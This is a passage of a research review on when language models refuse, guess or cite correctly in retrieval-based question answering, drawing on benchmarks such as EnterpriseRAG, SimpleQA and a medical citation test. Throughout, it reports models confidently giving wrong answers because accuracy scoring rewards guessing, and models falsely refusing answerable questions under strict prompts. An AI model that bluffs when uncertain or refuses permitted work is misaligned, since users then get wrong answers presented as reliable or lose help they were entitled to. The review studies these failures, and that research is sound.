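On the knowledge gaps, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of correct refusals, 42.7%, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused only 6.6%. When Kimi K2 Thinking graded the answers in a check on the judges' reliability, the rates were 33.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 10.1% for GPT-4.1. Its grades agreed with human labels on 87% of the refusals in a small sample, so grading errors are unlikely to explain such low rates.

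The benchmark does not report false refusals, which makes it harder to tell good judgement from general caution. But Opus also had the highest answer coverage (the share of relevant information in the documents that a reply includes) on the noisy items, at 68.5%, so it doesn't seem to have led on refusals just by refusing everything.

### Does an explicit protocol help?

Not every EnterpriseRAG prompt includes a knowledge protocol, so Miao and colleagues compared items with and without one. All 13 models pointed out conflicts significantly more often when the prompt had a protocol (113 items) than when it didn't (193 items). For knowledge gaps, the refusal rate changed significantly in only two models (157 items with a protocol, 69 without). Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly less often with a protocol, though the difference could be chance.

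Miao and colleagues suggest that a contradiction is easier for a model to spot than a gap because both statements are in the text. To spot a gap, a model has to detect that information is missing and separate what it learned in training from what is in the text. This explanation fits the two-step account of refusal, but the comparison supports that account only weakly.

Miao and colleagues did not assign the protocols at random. Legal prompts have an average of 3.45 protocol rules and financial prompts 1.72, so prompts with a protocol may differ in subject and difficulty from those without. The protocol category also includes rules about citations, so some prompts in the "with protocol" group may have had no instruction about what to do when evidence is missing.

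Scoring may also explain part of the contrast. A reply gets credit for recognising a conflict only if it explicitly describes the contradiction, so a model that detected the conflict and used the more reliable source without mentioning the conflict would score zero. Instructing a model to report conflicts would raise this score even if the model got no better at finding them.

The refusal comparison also used too few questions to rule out a moderate benefit from the protocol. For a model that refused about a quarter of the questions, a difference of less than about 12 percentage points would not have been significant.

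### Strict adherence and size

EnterpriseRAG includes four Qwen3 reasoning models of different sizes, and the table gives their results on the noisy items. The "expected" column shows what the strict score would be, given the loose score, if every prompt had 8.4 requirements and the model's failures on them were independent.

| Model | Loose adherence | Strict adherence | Expected strict adherence | Answer faithfulness |
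|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 12.3% | 9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0% | 14.3% | 11% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.2% | 15.9% | 11% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 83.8% | 26.8% | 23% | 67.1% |

Strict adherence more than doubles between the 8B and 235B models, while answer faithfulness barely changes. Miao and colleagues conclude that following many requirements at once is an emergent ability that needs substantial scale. The compounding of small differences in per-requirement success explains the pattern about as well. A model that satisfies each requirement 84% of the time will satisfy all eight far more often than one that satisfies each 76% of the time. All four models did slightly better than this calculation predicts, and the largest model's margin was no bigger than the others'.

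The models in this series also differ in more than size. The three smaller ones are from the original Qwen3 release, while the largest is a July 2025 update with further training. The largest is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 32B model. Among the three smaller models, a fourfold increase in size raised strict adherence by only 3.6 points, or about 16 of the 447 items.

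Two standard Qwen3 models from the July update allow a cleaner comparison. One has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and the other has 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active. The larger model had higher strict adherence (20.8% against 13.2%) and recognised more conflicts (37.5% against 28.5%). But its refusal rate, judging by the paper's other figures, was only about 10%, compared with 6.6% for the smaller model. Greater size helped more with following instructions in general than with refusing.

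### Reasoning and standard versions

Training to reason affected refusals more than size did. Miao and colleagues compared Qwen3-235B-Thinking with Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters and comes from the same update. The reasoning version refused in roughly 28% of the knowledge gaps and the Instruct version in roughly 10%, a difference of 18.1 points. The reasoning version's strict adherence was also 6.1 to 10.6 points higher, depending on the retrieval fault.

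On the noisy items, the reasoning version did better than the standard version mainly on the knowledge protocols, satisfying 82.5% of these rules compared with 76.3%. The two did equally well on persona rules. But the reasoning version's replies left out slightly more of the relevant information, with answer coverage of 64.1% compared with 67.1%.

Results for two DeepSeek models were less consistent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, recognised 44.3% of conflicts, compared with 29.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in standard mode. But their strict adherence on noisy items was almost identical, at 21.9% and 22.1%. The two models are also less closely matched than the Qwen pair, because V3.1 came out about three months after the tested version of R1.

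### One added sentence, five models

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 change a refusal instruction while keeping the questions fixed, and fewer do so across several sizes of one model family. Chandradevan and colleagues come closest. They tested a second version of their prompt with one added sentence, which told the model to answer "unknown" and not guess if the search results did not support an answer. The table covers the 257 questions from Natural Questions, with the answers missing from the search index.

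| Model | Refusals, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after | Right answers from memory, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% → 19.5% | 79.0% → 75.5% | 4.3% → 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% → 33.5% | 69.6% → 59.9% | 5.8% → 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% → 24.9% | 50.6% → 48.6% | 14.8% → 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% → 11.3% | 35.0% → 30.0% | 35.0% → 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% → 21.4% | 52.9% → 50.6% | 41.6% → 22.2% |

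The two Qwen models come from one release and have the same basic design, so they give the best evidence on the effect of size. The instruction to refuse raised refusals by 12.1 points in the 32B model but by only 4.3 points in the 8B model, which could be chance. On the 300 HotpotQA questions, the increases were 9.7 and 5.4 points. Even with the instruction, the 32B model answered most of the Natural Questions items that it should have refused.

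The instruction changed Opus the most, but its wrong answers fell by only 2.3 points. Nearly all of its extra refusals replaced correct answers from memory. This is a clear improvement under the source-bound rule, because Opus should not have given those answers, but under the knowledge-bound rule it made Opus less useful and hardly any safer.

The added sentence did little harm to accuracy on questions that the search could answer. Across the five models and both sets of questions, the change ranged from −2.0 to +3.4 points.

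The position of an instruction also matters. Chandradevan and colleagues added a similar suggestion to answer "unknown" to the search tool's message that it had found nothing reliable. Haiku's refusal rate on Natural Questions rose from 34.2% with the plain message to 69.6% with the suggestion. Opus's rate rose only from 2.7% to 5.4%, a much smaller effect than the instruction in its main prompt had.

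*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) found similar differences between model families on questions about images. Instructions to refuse raised refusal rates by 18 to 45 points in every comparison. When one of these instructions came after the question instead of before it, two InternVL models refused about 8 points less often, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 14.9 points more often. The best wording and position for one model may therefore not suit another.

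### What stricter wording costs

The source-bound rule can produce very high refusal rates when the task is simple. *DeclineCraft* asks about the video game *Minecraft*, including features added after its search index's cut-off date. In one test, six open models received a single passage per question and RefusalBench's prompt, which restricts them to that passage. They refused 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model and its settings. These rates are far higher than in EnterpriseRAG, perhaps because the models had one passage to check and fewer other requirements to meet.

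They also refused 33–78% of the answerable questions, compared with 5–19% under a prompt that let them use their own knowledge. But only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage that contained the answer. The models correctly followed the instruction when they refused many of the others, so these figures greatly overstate how often the wording made them refuse wrongly.

*PrismRAG* (2025), a paper on making retrieval systems more factual, compared two similar prompts, only one of which stressed saying "I don't know" when the information was insufficient. The emphasis raised non-answers from 12.1% to 21.4%. Wrong answers fell by 3.2 percentage points and right answers by 6.0, so the model lost about two right answers for each wrong one it avoided.

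When every passage in Setiawan's test came from the articles that held the answer, the share of questions that models answered fell by an average of 12.4 points under the plain refusal rule. The smallest model, Phi-4-mini, had the largest drop, at about 28 points, compared with 6.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3 for Qwen2.5 7B. The models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason for the difference. Across the three models, 54% of the answers that disappeared had been wrong.

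A better prompt can still improve a small model's judgement about when to refuse. *DeclineCraft* tested Qwen2.5 3B with the prompt template that Abstain-R1's developers used to train their model. The template raised the rate of correct refusals from 35.7% to 75.7%, but reduced the share of answerable questions that the model attempted from about 98% to 75.9%. The average of the two rates rose from 67% to 76%, so the model was not simply refusing more questions at random.

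Asking models to reason about the evidence before deciding helped less in Setiawan's test. When two of the five passages were replaced with unhelpful ones, the false refusal rate was 8.7% under the plain rule and 11.5% under the reasoning prompt, counting only questions the model had answered correctly with better passages.

Setiawan also tested passages that were clear but false. One replaced a singer's name, "Tami Lynn", with "Anne Archer". Models answered 58.2% of such questions with no refusal rule, 41.6% with the plain rule and 37.8% when the prompt asked them to reason first. Setiawan counts all these answers as failures to refuse, although the rule called for refusal only if the context did not contain enough information, and the altered passage did contain an answer. Under the plain rule, 63% of the answers repeated the planted name, as expected from a model that followed the instruction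 and relied on the passage.

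## Why do models give confident wrong answers, and can they be caught?

Models guess partly because most benchmarks score a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses when uncertain will outscore one that refuses. Checks outside the model can catch some of the resulting errors, but they also block correct answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, set out the argument about scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and revised it for Nature in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

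### How the errors begin

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

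The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose a classifier must sort statements, half of them valid and half randomly chosen errors. A language model can act as this classifier if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If the classifier gets a share m of the statements wrong, the model's error rate when it writes is at least 2m − V/E − δ, where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that cut-off.

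For a birthday, V/E is tiny because 364 of the possible dates are wrong, and pre-training pushes δ towards zero. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore write many false ones. For facts with no pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

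The bound only covers models before post-training, which could teach them to refuse. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered only from a fixed list, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never make up a fact. They blame scoring for the guesses that survive post-training.

### Why guessing beats refusing

Right-or-wrong marking doesn't penalize errors, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

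They propose putting a confidence threshold t in the prompt, giving one point for a right answer and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so t is the break-even confidence. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (The 2025 version misprints this as two.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should refuse. One that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

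Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several of the benchmarks described earlier do it. The new idea is to tell the model the penalty with each question, so that the same model can guess freely in a quiz and decline to answer when a mistake would be serious.

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, to show how accuracy scores discourage refusals. They added a check in which each model answered twice and refused if it judged that its answers disagreed. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from the models' published scores with and without a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

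| Model | Right answers, without → with check | Wrong answers, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right one. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would leave it out. Even with retrieval, right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing when the search fails to find the answer.

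### Objections to the scoring argument

The experiment shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that they caused today's models to guess. Establishing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer by changing the reward during training. A moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This makes it plausible that accuracy scores led models to guess, though it provides little evidence about how much public leaderboards influence developers.

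Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. A model could learn to refuse well when a test's instructions include penalties for wrong answers, but keep guessing when the prompt includes no such penalties.

The proposal also fits grounded question answering imperfectly, because its threshold applies to the probability that an answer is true. Under the proposal, a model that is 95% confident of the Forth Bridge's opening date from memory should answer at t = 0.9 even if no passage gives the date, but the source-bound rule requires it to refuse. A grounded version would need to apply the threshold to the probability that the passages support the answer.

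Models may also fail to follow the threshold. The four models in the SimpleQA test refused more often as the threshold increased, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to always guess. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to refuse every question.

Smaller models respond even less to the threshold t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At t = 0.75, they refused 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they refused 91%. Yet with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the refusal rate by 0.8 points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models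 to refuse more often at a higher threshold. A high refusal rate may therefore reflect the prompt's wording more than any judgement of risk.

To find out why, Moon showed the models a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the probability threshold for answering and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.037. Two models with about 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. In three families, the larger model responded more to the threshold than the smaller one. But when Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their refusals by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could partly apply a probability they were given, but this hardly affected their ordinary answers.

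There is better evidence that some larger models use their own confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured each model's confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Low initial confidence predicted abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the alternatives they considered.

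They also changed Gemma's internal activity directly, using the difference between its activity on high- and low-confidence questions. Pushing the activity towards high confidence made Gemma abstain less, and pushing it towards low confidence made it abstain more.

A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer and still do so poorly. According to Moon's account of the study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%. With four options, even a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a calibrated model should have abstained on almost none. Model size can't fully explain why these results differ from Moon's, because Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and, in the threshold test, told models to rate their confidence before deciding whether to answer.

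### Did larger models guess more?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The early models often avoided questions they could not answer. Later models, which were larger and trained more to follow instructions, gave more right answers but also more plausible wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions.

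The result is dated, since the models are from 2023 or earlier. Its main comparison also changed model size and tuning together, so the extra guessing may have come from training the models to be helpful rather than from their size.

Current guess rates do not follow such a simple pattern. The table gives results from AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues' test of memory without retrieval. The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

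| Model | Date | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are close in general ability, with scores of 60 and 59 on Artificial Analysis's overall index at their top settings, but one guesses on 11% of the questions it can't answer correctly and the other on 50%. This gap probably comes from how the developers trained the models. It also weakens any claim that leaderboards force every developer to build a model that guesses.

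The two OpenAI tiers differ much less. Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Astra and guesses slightly less often when it lacks the answer, but it may still give more wrong answers overall. Suppose, using invented accuracies, that Astra answered 60% of questions correctly and Sol 50%. Astra would then answer 59% of the remaining 40% wrongly, or about 24% of all questions, and Sol would answer about 28% wrongly. A more accurate model can therefore guess more often when it lacks the answer and still give users fewer wrong answers.

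None of these rates measures how a model behaves when it is given passages to answer from. A model that often guesses from memory might read a document carefully, and even a model that refuses when it doesn't know the answer might copy a wrong date from a passage.

### What relevant and irrelevant passages do to confidence

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou and colleagues studied models' confidence when they are given retrieved passages. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average of (c − o)², where c is the model's confidence in an answer and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence contributes 0.01 to the average if right and 0.81 if wrong, before dividing by the number of answers. A model that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

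The main experiments used Llama models on English questions and Qwen models on Chinese ones, all with about 7 billion parameters, so they can't show an effect of size. A model wrote 16 answers to each question, and one measure of its confidence was the share that agreed with the most common answer. The table gives Brier scores for this measure on the RGB questions, excluding refusals.

| Passages supplied | Llama, English | Qwen, Chinese |
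|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| Five relevant, five irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| One relevant, nineteen irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.075 |

A single relevant passage among ten cut the Brier score by more than two-thirds in both languages. Adding ten more irrelevant passages hardly changed the score. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models can detect whether useful information is available.

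Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, though. If a model always reported 100% confidence, raising its accuracy from 40% to 86% would improve its Brier score from 0.60 to 0.14, even though its confidence still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The result also depends on how confidence is measured. When Llama stated its confidence in the same reply as its answer, its Brier score was 0.445 with no passages, 0.208 with one relevant passage among ten and 0.139 with ten irrelevant ones, so the irrelevant passages improved the score more.

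When models were given only irrelevant passages, they refused questions they could have answered from memory and were overconfident in the answers they did give. Qwen2.5 7B refused 35.5% of the questions that Zhou and colleagues judged it should answer. When it did answer, it was right only 16.8% of the time, compared with 41.1% when it had no passages.

### R-tuning and in-context fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues then trained the models to refuse in two ways. R-tuning first finds the questions a model gets wrong without passages, then trains it to answer "I don't know" to those and correctly to the rest. In-context fine-tuning adds passages to the training examples, so that the model practises with the kind of input it will receive later. They tried several mixtures of passages:

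- With irrelevant passages only, the target was the right answer if the model already knew it and "I don't know" if it did not.
- With relevant passages, alone or mixed with irrelevant ones, the target was always the right answer.
- A combined version used the examples with irrelevant passages only and the mixed ones.

The next table shows the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals among Qwen2.5 7B's replies, calculated from the published precision and refusal rates.

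| Training | Ten irrelevant: right | Ten irrelevant: wrong | Ten irrelevant: refused | One relevant of ten: right | One relevant of ten: wrong | One relevant of ten: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 53.0% | 36.3% | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0% |
| R-tuning | 8.3% | 20.0% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant only | 33.4% | 24.3% | 42.3% | 64.3% | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| In-context, relevant only | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 82.7% | 17.3% | 0% |
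| In-context, mixed passages | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 82.0% | 18.0% | 0% |
| In-context, combined | 41.0% | 53.0% | 6.0% | 82.7% | 17.3% | 0% |

R-tuning made the model refuse about twice as often when the passages were irrelevant, and its false refusal rate rose from 35.5% to 67.8%. In-context training with irrelevant passages lowered that rate to 27.0% and tripled the share of right answers, apparently because the model learned to ignore bad passages and answer from memory. But it became too ready to ignore passages, and when one did contain the answer, it refused 23% of the questions and its share of right answers fell by 22 points.

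Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context fine-tuning reduces false refusals. For two of the versions, false refusals fell only because the model stopped refusing altogether. Those two also had the best or nearly the best calibration when refusals were counted, so a well-calibrated model may still fail to refuse when it should.

All these judgements follow the knowledge-bound rule. Under the source-bound rule, the model should refuse every question when all ten passages are irrelevant. R-tuning then becomes the best method in the table, at 71.7%, and the versions that never refuse become the worst.

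### Eight AI search products in early 2025

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight commercial AI search products. They gave each product 200 excerpts from news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the source in its first three results. They reported their findings that March in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review.

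The products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity's error rate was 37% and Grok 3's was 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

Two paid products, Perplexity Pro at $20 a month and Grok 3 at $40, gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. This resembles the pattern in the 2024 Nature study, but price doesn't reliably indicate model size. Grok 3 was a newer generation than the free Grok 2, and the paid and free products may have searched differently.

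Some of the failures came from searching. Several publishers blocked the products' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so a product might have had no access to the article. The researchers expected it to decline to answer when that happened. They ran each query only once, and their test can't distinguish a wrong answer that began with a failed search from one that began with a misread page. New models have come out for nearly two years since the test, so its error rates are weak evidence about current products.

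### Confidence thresholds outside the model

A system can apply the threshold itself instead of asking the model to follow one. It gets a confidence estimate for each answer and shows the answer only if the estimate is high enough. Joren and colleagues' selective generation does this and also uses a sufficiency label. Models are often overconfident, so the estimate needs correcting first. In RefusalBench, for example, the leading models rated most of their replies "very confident".

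Moon used a measure called P(True). After a model answers, it gets the question and its answer in a new chat and judges whether the answer is correct. The software reads the probability the model gives to "correct" and adjusts it using questions with known answers. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" prompt for the 12 small models.

| Threshold | Answered, external threshold | Accuracy of those answers | Answered, "I abstain" prompt | Accuracy of those answers |
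|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% |

Unlike the prompt, the external threshold made the system more selective as the stakes rose. At t = 0.5, the system scored clearly higher with the external threshold than with the prompt, mostly because it answered far more questions. At the two higher values of t, the gains were small or uncertain.

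These results used labelled questions from the same test to adjust the confidence estimates. When Moon adjusted them on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the system answered too often and scored worse at t = 0.75 than if it had refused everything. A company could face the same problem if it set its threshold on common questions and its users then asked about rare ones. The method also needs an extra query for every answer and enough labelled examples. For one 7-billion-parameter model at t = 0.75, adjusting with 100 examples scored below refusing everything, while 200 scored slightly above it.

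A system that retrieves passages can also compare the model's uncertainty with and without them. Zhou and colleagues used this comparison to judge whether the model already knew the answer or the passages had helped, and applied a refusal threshold only if neither seemed true. With ten irrelevant passages, this cut the untrained model's false refusal rate from 77.0% under a plain threshold to 28.2%. Overall accuracy, which counts proper refusals as correct, rose from 43.7% to 52.3%. If each uncertainty estimate takes 16 answers, as in their other experiments, one question requires 32 answers. The method also lets the model answer from memory, so it would not suit a system that must answer only from its sources.

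### Small detectors that check the passages first

Another check runs before the model writes anything. A detector predicts whether the passages contain the answer to the question. If they don't, the system can refuse or search again without generating a reply. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) tested encoders for this job in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*. An encoder is a language model that outputs a label or a set of numbers instead of writing a reply. RoBERTa-large, one of the best they tested, has 355 million parameters.

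The encoders were trained on labelled pairs of questions and texts, then compared with Llama models and two commercial models. SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA test whether a passage answers a question. TREC-COVID and Touché test whether a document is relevant to a search, which is a looser standard. The last column compares the computation needed for each check.

| Detector | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TREC-COVID | Touché | Computation, Llama 8B = 1 |
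|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained | 90.2% | 88.5% | 75.7% | 79.2% | 1/15 |
| ModernBERT-base, trained | 86.4% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 81.3% | 1/31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompt only | 55.2% | 55.3% | 37.5% | 40.8% | 1/6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 81.9% | 79.4% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 91.1% | 92.3% | 75.5% | 86.1% | 1 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 95.5% | 98.1% | 76.1% | 84.9% | Not given |

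Larger Llama models clearly did better with prompting alone. Training mattered more than size, since RoBERTa-large beat the prompted 8B model on all four datasets with less than a twentieth as many parameters. GPT-4o was still well ahead on the two question-answering sets. Abbes and colleagues write that encoders cut inference costs by up to 1,000 times, but their own figures show a reduction of about 15 to 50 times compared with Llama 8B.

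Accuracy alone does not show whether a detector more often misses refusals or makes false ones. Several encoders that did poorly on SQuAD 2.0 scored about 86% on NewsQA, possibly because most NewsQA questions share the same label. If so, a score of 88.5% would be a modest achievement. The tests covered only single documents, not questions that need facts from several passages, and the detectors did not look for contradictions.

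Model A from the earlier scoring example gives a rough idea of what such a detector could do. The model answered 18 of the 30 questions it should have refused, and it answered 63 of the other 70 correctly. If a detector were right 90% of the time on both kinds of question, and its errors were unrelated to the model's, it would miss about 2 of the 18 wrongly answered questions and block about 6 of the 63 right answers. Model A also gave 5 wrong answers to questions that the passages did answer. Nearly all of those would get through, because the detector doesn't check the model's reply.

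## Do larger models cite their sources more accurately?

Larger models usually cite more accurately than smaller ones released alongside them, but vendor and generation often matter more than size. The best evidence comes from a medical test in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave fourteen models the same source text and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. GPT-5.4 fully backed 75.6% of its claims, and GPT-5.4 mini 60.3%. But the older GPT-5 mini scored highest of all fourteen, at 78.3%, and Claude Opus 5 fully backed only 37.1%.

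### From a claim to a supporting quote

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a busy nurse could check an answer without opening another document. They had GPT-4o mini write three questions about each of 74 subsections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, for a total of 222 questions. For each subsection, one question asks for a fact, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss a treatment with a patient.

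DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected the relevant guideline sections once for each question, and all fourteen models answered from that selection, so search quality can't explain the differences in their scores. In a separate check, this search method found the subsection a question was based on about 92% of the time. Every question has an answer in the guidelines, so this measures citation under good conditions and isn't much of a test of refusal.

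The prompt asks for two or three short sentences. After each claim, the model must name a guideline section and copy a short passage from it. Each sentence then goes through four checks, which the researchers call a claim funnel:

1. A language model decides whether the sentence makes a clinical claim that needs a source.
2. Software checks whether the claim has a citation. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
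3. Software checks whether the quote appears in the cited section, ignoring small differences in formatting and allowing an ellipsis.
4. An LLM judge reads the question, the claim and its quotes, but not the guideline, and decides whether the quotes support every point of the claim.

The final rate is the share of all claims that pass every check. This test of citation correctness is stricter than ALCE's, in which a whole 100-word passage can count as support.

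Claude Opus 5 wrote 674 sentences, of which 658 made claims. It cited a source for 645 of those claims, and all 645 had at least one quote that matched the guideline. The quotes supported at least part of 643 claims but fully supported only 244, which gives the final rate of 37.1%. So 13 claims failed the first two citation checks, and 401 failed the last.

Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 345 claims, 258 had a citation. Of those, 195 had a matching quote, and 162 of these had at least partial support. Full support was found for 86 claims, or 24.9% of the original 345.

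### Tiers from the same vendor

The table shows the share of each model's claims that passed each stage. The "average" column is the mean of three runs of the whole test, and the last column also counts claims whose missing evidence was found in a later search.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a matching quote | Fully supported | Fully supported, average | Supported after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
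| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 78.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 79.9% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 13.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 60.5% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 41.2% | 85.1% |
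| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 39.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 25.8% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 70.7% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 65.0% | 90.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 81.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 21.9% | 43.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 36.7% | 88.4% |

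The DeepSeek models give the clearest comparison by size, because they belong to one release and Pro is known to have more than five times as many parameters as Flash. Pro's final rate was 12 to 19 points higher in each of the three runs. GPT-5.4 also scored higher than GPT-5.4 mini every time, by 12 to 15 points.

The Claude results are harder to interpret. Opus 5 was 12 points ahead of Haiku 4.5, but Haiku is from an older generation. Opus led Sonnet 5, the next tier down in its own generation, by only 2 points on average. GLM-5.2 and GLM-4.7-Flash also differ in both tier and generation.

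GPT-5 mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 in all three runs, but never by more than 2.7 points, so the two are roughly tied. The three OpenAI "mini" models scored from 13% to 78%, a far wider gap than between any two tiers of the same generation. Their scores didn't rise steadily with each release, as GPT-5.4 mini did clearly worse than the older GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 mini, the weakest model in the test, was also the only one not trained to reason.

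DeepSeek-V4-Flash was both the judge and one of the models tested, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison of tiers. On claims with matching quotes, Pro led Flash by 13 points with Flash as judge, 17 with GPT-5 mini and 16 with Grok 4.3. GPT-5.4 led its mini version by 15, 15 and 19 points under the same three judges, respectively.

### Missing and misquoted citations

GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash failed to attach a matching quote to more than 40% of their claims. The other eleven models attached one to at least 90% of theirs.

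The three models failed in different ways. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where they counted only for the last claim. If a citation could count for up to five claims before it, the share of claims with a citation would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%. Much of that model's failure therefore came from where it placed its citations, although a reader would still have to work out which quote belonged to which claim. GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes gave no citation at all.

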